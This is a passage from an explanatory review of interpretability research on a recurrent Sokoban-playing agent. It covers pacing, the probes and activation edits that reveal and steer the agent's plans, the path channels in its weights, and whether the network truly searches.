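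The FAR.AI results on ordinary levels also suggest that distance matters. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first, to find the shortest solution to each level. These solutions tended to be longer for levels that needed more thinking steps. But the number of thinking steps had little relation to how many positions A* had to expand by finding the positions that could follow. A* estimated how far each position was from a solution by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls. The weak relation suggests that the network does not search in the same way with the same estimate, though it could be searching in another way.

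Gradual progress along a corridor does not require the network to compare plans either. A network could mark the square beside an unreached box as one the agent must visit, then mark the neighbouring corridor square, and continue until it reaches the entrance. It would need more ticks for a longer corridor and would learn not to block the entrance, without generating two plans or comparing their outcomes. Extra computation can help with many tasks that involve this kind of step-by-step calculation. *Looped Actor* (2026), which studies agents that repeat a shared block of computation before acting, cites a proof by Ghugare and colleagues that on some tasks, policies with more computation succeed where more limited ones fail. The thinking-step test is therefore good evidence of iterative computation, but it can't establish that the computation is a search.

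### Pacing

FAR.AI's agent also makes wasted moves that resemble taking time to think. On some levels, it walks back and forth without touching a box and returns to an earlier position, which the team calls pacing. In one example, the agent went up and down several times before its first push. When given six thinking steps, it walked straight to the first box and then played the same solution.

The agent loses 0.1 points with each move when it paces, and the board stays unchanged, but each move gives the network three more ticks. If the agent paces to gain computation, it should do so mostly before committing to a solution, and thinking steps should be able to replace the pacing. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested both predictions on medium levels. After removing duplicates, they had recorded 13,702 cycles, which are sequences of moves that return the game to an earlier state.

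In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that most cycles began within the first five steps of an episode. The median start was step 4 and the mean was 8.3, so a minority began much later. When the agent had six thinking steps at the start of the episode, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.

The team replaced each cycle, wherever it occurred, with the same number of thinking steps. After 82% of these replacements, the agent began no new cycle for at least as many steps as the original had lasted. In at least 60% of levels, its next 30 or more moves were identical to those it had made after walking the cycle. This is a long match, since the median solution to an unfiltered training level is 30 steps. In these levels, the agent gained almost nothing from walking the cycle that it could not gain from standing still. In the remaining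 levels, what the agent saw while walking or small differences in its memory may have changed its later moves.

Some cycles may be accidents. In a test level with two equally good routes to a box, the agent took three steps to the right, returned to its starting point and went left. This gave it 18 extra ticks, but indecision explains the detour just as well as a learned habit of moving to gain thinking time. Thinking steps would reduce both kinds of cycle, because they give the network time to settle on a route before it moves. FAR.AI found that thinking steps removed about 60% of early cycles in DRC(1,1), compared with 75% in DRC(3,3), and suggested that more of the smaller network's cycles are accidental.

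The team also trained a probe to detect from the network's activity whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cycles and false alarms, was 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes. The probe therefore found no clear internal signal for pacing. The agent could still have learned to pace without one, if training rewarded harmless moves whenever the network had not yet settled on a push.

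## Looking inside the network to judge whether it plans

Behavioural tests can't settle whether the DRC plans or has learned very good rules of thumb, so researchers have examined its internal activity. Their answers depend partly on what they count as planning.

Guez and colleagues used behaviour to judge whether the agent plans, because a definition based on mechanism could exclude a near-perfect imitation of a planner. This is a good argument if only the quality of play matters, but testing can confirm the imitation only on the positions tried. Two networks that play identically on 10 by 10 boards may fail in different ways on larger ones, and knowing their mechanisms helps to predict how.

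Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The agent does not need an explicit model of the world, as long as it predicts consequences in some way.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple probe can read the plan from the network's activity, and if editing that activity changes the agent's behaviour to match the edited plan. Search requires the network to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. A network that extended a single route by fixed rules would have a plan without searching.

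### Reading the plan with probes

Bush and colleagues trained some probes to predict whether the agent would step onto a given square of the board again, and in which direction. They trained others to predict whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe classified every square as up, down, left, right or never, using only the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at that square.

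The correct answer for most squares is "never", so the probes were scored by macro F1, which gives all five answers equal weight. The best probes scored 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for agent moves. Probes that were given only the contents of the same square on the board scored about 0.25 and 0.23.

Giving the box probe a 3 by 3 patch of activity raised its score only to 0.95, while giving the raw-board probe a 3 by 3 patch of the board raised its score to 0.52. The network therefore stores at each square information that an observer would have to work out from the surrounding squares. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The box routes contained fewer mistakes than the agent's walking routes, which suggests that the network computes the pushes first and the walking afterwards.

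FAR.AI trained similar probes on the hard levels, and they achieved F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

To see how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps in each of 1,000 episodes and read the plan after each of the 15 ticks. The plan's accuracy, measured as agreement with what the agent later did, rose over the ticks in all three layers. This shows the network settling on a course of action, but not whether that course is a good one.

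At training checkpoints where extra ticks improved the agent's plan more, thinking also helped it solve more additional levels. This gain was also larger at checkpoints where the probes could read the plan more accurately. The correlation is strong, but many abilities improve together early in training, so we can't conclude from it that better plans caused the gain.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that when the agent began a pacing cycle, the box probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same time steps in episodes where it was not pacing. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. The predicted plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37 outside them. Pacing therefore tends to happen while the plan is unfinished. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a less accurate plan has more room to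 improve and the comparison matched only the time step.

### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the DRC uses its apparent plan, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push one box by a short or long route. Each set contained 25 designs in eight orientations.

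The agent normally took the short route. To redirect it, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the network's activity along that route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

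| Layer edited | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results for agent routes varied widely between vectors. Disturbing the short route is evidently sometimes enough to divert the agent. The box result at layer 3 is the most convincing because random edits there almost never worked.

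Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They made 200 more levels like the corridor levels used to test thinking time, and the agent solved none of them without thinking steps. Adding a vector at the corridor entrance that represented "the agent will walk in here" let it solve many of them, and the edit worked best at layer 2. It supplied part of the plan that the network otherwise needed extra ticks to work out.

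FAR.AI tested edits on the hard levels with a more precise method. If $h$ is the network's activity, $p$ is the probe's weight vector for the desired direction and $\alpha$ is the score that the probe should give, the edited activity is

$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}$$

This edit is the smallest change that raises the score to $\alpha$. For example, if $p=(3,4)$, $h=(1,1)$ and $\alpha=32$, the current score is $h\cdot p = 7$, which is 25 too low. The squared length of $p$ is 25, so the edit adds $p$ once and gives $h'=(4,5)$. The new score is $12+20=32$. Applying the edit again changes nothing, whereas Bush and colleagues' method always adds $p$, so a second application would give $(7,9)$. FAR.AI also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

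The box edits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. The agent seemed to resist pushes that led to obvious dead ends, so the team also tried all three alternative directions for each push. At least one worked in 82.5% of cases. Three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the 82.5% figure is not evidence that dead ends caused the failures.

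Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% at best, far below Bush and colleagues' 98.8%. The levels probably explain much of this difference. In the handmade levels, the agent was walking freely towards the boxes, while on hard levels the planned pushes determine many of its moves.

### How the weights build a plan

In the path-channel paper, first posted in June 2025 and revised in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues went from studying the plan to studying the weights that produce it. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's output, 32 in each layer, and identified 59 as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, high activity at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. The other 37 channels mark objects such as targets, signal the next action, or have no clear meaning.

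To check these labels, the team erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous environment step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

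The network starts a route with kernels that respond to the image and activate path channels near boxes and targets. Other kernels, which the team calls plan extension kernels, then spread this activity to neighbouring squares. For a push to the right, a forward kernel extends the route rightwards from the box, and a backward kernel extends it leftwards from the target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

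Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from spreading into them. The extension kernels can also carry this negative activity back along a route, erasing the route. In one 20 by 20 level, the network traced a route backwards from the target. The route continued straight through a junction and eventually hit a wall. Negative activity then spread back towards the junction, and the network developed the other branch, which led to a solution. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

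They repeated this edit at blocked squares in 512 levels. The edit kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, and in 49% for channels that represent moves within about ten steps. Negative activity in the short-term channels also serves other purposes, which may explain the lower figure.

If several routes remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square until the strongest dominates. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so a square can represent both a push to the right for the first box and a later push down for another. Once the first push is complete, the second moves into a short-term channel.

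The detailed tracing and the ablations were done on one trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more with different random seeds and labelled their channels automatically. All four had short- and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most showed clear suppression between directions. This is good evidence that DRC(3,3) reliably learns this procedure on Sokoban, though other architectures might learn a different one.

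### Larger boards

The DRC's convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but its final fully connected layer accepts only 10-by-10 boards. In the 2024 work, FAR.AI replaced that layer with small probes that read the next action. Without retraining, the modified network solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15, but failed on every larger one, regardless of how much computation time it had.

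The path channels revealed why. Activity faded as a route grew longer, because training had made the extension kernels only strong enough for small boards. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, and versions of the junction level up to 40 by 40. On much larger boards, the routes faded again. Stronger scaling could make the activity chaotic, and at a factor of 1.4 the plan for a 40 by 40 level became stuck in a loop. (The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the successful factor and its appendix gives 1.2, so a replicator should try both.)

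This repair strongly supports the account of the weights, because the researchers used that account to choose what to change. It also partly rebuts the imitation argument, since the weakness was not apparent from good play on 10 by 10 boards.

### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues think the network plans. They observed plans extending forward from boxes and backward from targets, often along several routes in a single tick. They compared this process to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal until the two paths meet.

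Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from handmade levels. In some, the network first planned a short route through a corridor, then replaced it with a longer one when the agent could not have got behind the box to push it. In others, it assigned two boxes to one target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network planned another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes failed to switch to it. These are selected examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

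FAR.AI's 2024 paper reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. The team found no evidence that the network holds several plans at once or has a mechanism for comparing their values. A probe applied to a whole layer predicted the critic's value estimate almost perfectly, but it was probably counting the squares that the agent would step on. Probes applied to individual squares predicted the value less well and showed no sign of separate values for competing plans. This is weak evidence, because a network could compare plans in a form that the probes would miss.

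The later weight analysis provides some of the missing evidence. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, the network's representations of both were active at the first tick. One became slightly stronger and suppressed the other within a few steps. Removing the connections that carry this suppression left both active. The network can therefore represent alternatives at the same time and choose between them.

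It is less clear what the network compares when it chooses between routes. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path channel to a value, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network chooses the stronger route. But unlike the training reward, which includes a penalty for each step, this signal is no lower for longer routes. The network usually chooses the shorter route only because that route connects first. The suppression also favours some directions over others, which can break a tie for reasons unrelated to reward.

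The researchers demonstrated the difference with two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left, the network chose the longer route, whose activity was stronger on arrival. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter.

This procedure meets Bush and colleagues' standard reasonably well, since the network forms routes, rejects those that hit obstacles and acts on the one that wins the competition between them. It meets FAR.AI's definition of search only if this competition counts as evaluating the routes' outcomes. The weight analysis explains how the network finds a route for one box, but not yet how it switches between boxes. It also has not shown the network comparing complete solutions, which matters because a good route for one box can block the others. In one simple level, the agent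 kept trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

The same uncertainty affects a larger claim. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the DRC's planning process and value-like signal prove that "mesa-optimizers" exist. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning, where those goals might differ from the ones that training rewarded. The claim is plausible if connecting boxes to targets counts as a goal and competition between routes counts as optimization. The evidence is incomplete if the definition requires the system to score whole outcomes against an objective. The known mismatch with the reward is harmless here because it mostly affects which of two workable routes the agent takes.

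### Other agents and an automated reanalysis

Probes can also decode plans from networks without recurrence, although refining a plan over several steps requires it. FAR.AI's box probe scored 84.5% on a ResNet, close to its result on the DRC. The ResNet has no memory, so it builds a new plan at every environment step, mainly in its early and middle layers, and the plan does not improve over successive steps. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, in DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), and, from preliminary probes, in a DRC trained on MiniPacman.

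Du and Chung used Bush and colleagues' work to test automated research in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026). They gave teams of six AI agents the research question, the Sokoban environment and a trained network, but withheld the published findings and disabled web access. Over three runs, the teams recovered an average of 8.3 of the 11 findings, compared with at most about 2 for other automated research systems. The teams did best at finding representations of future moves and had more trouble using them to steer the agent.

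None of the teams recovered the bidirectional planning. This is little evidence against it, because the scoring measured how much of the original paper the teams reproduced, and they may not have looked in the right place. The findings they did recover are not fully independent confirmation, because Chung co-authored both papers and the 2025 results may have been in the language models' training data.
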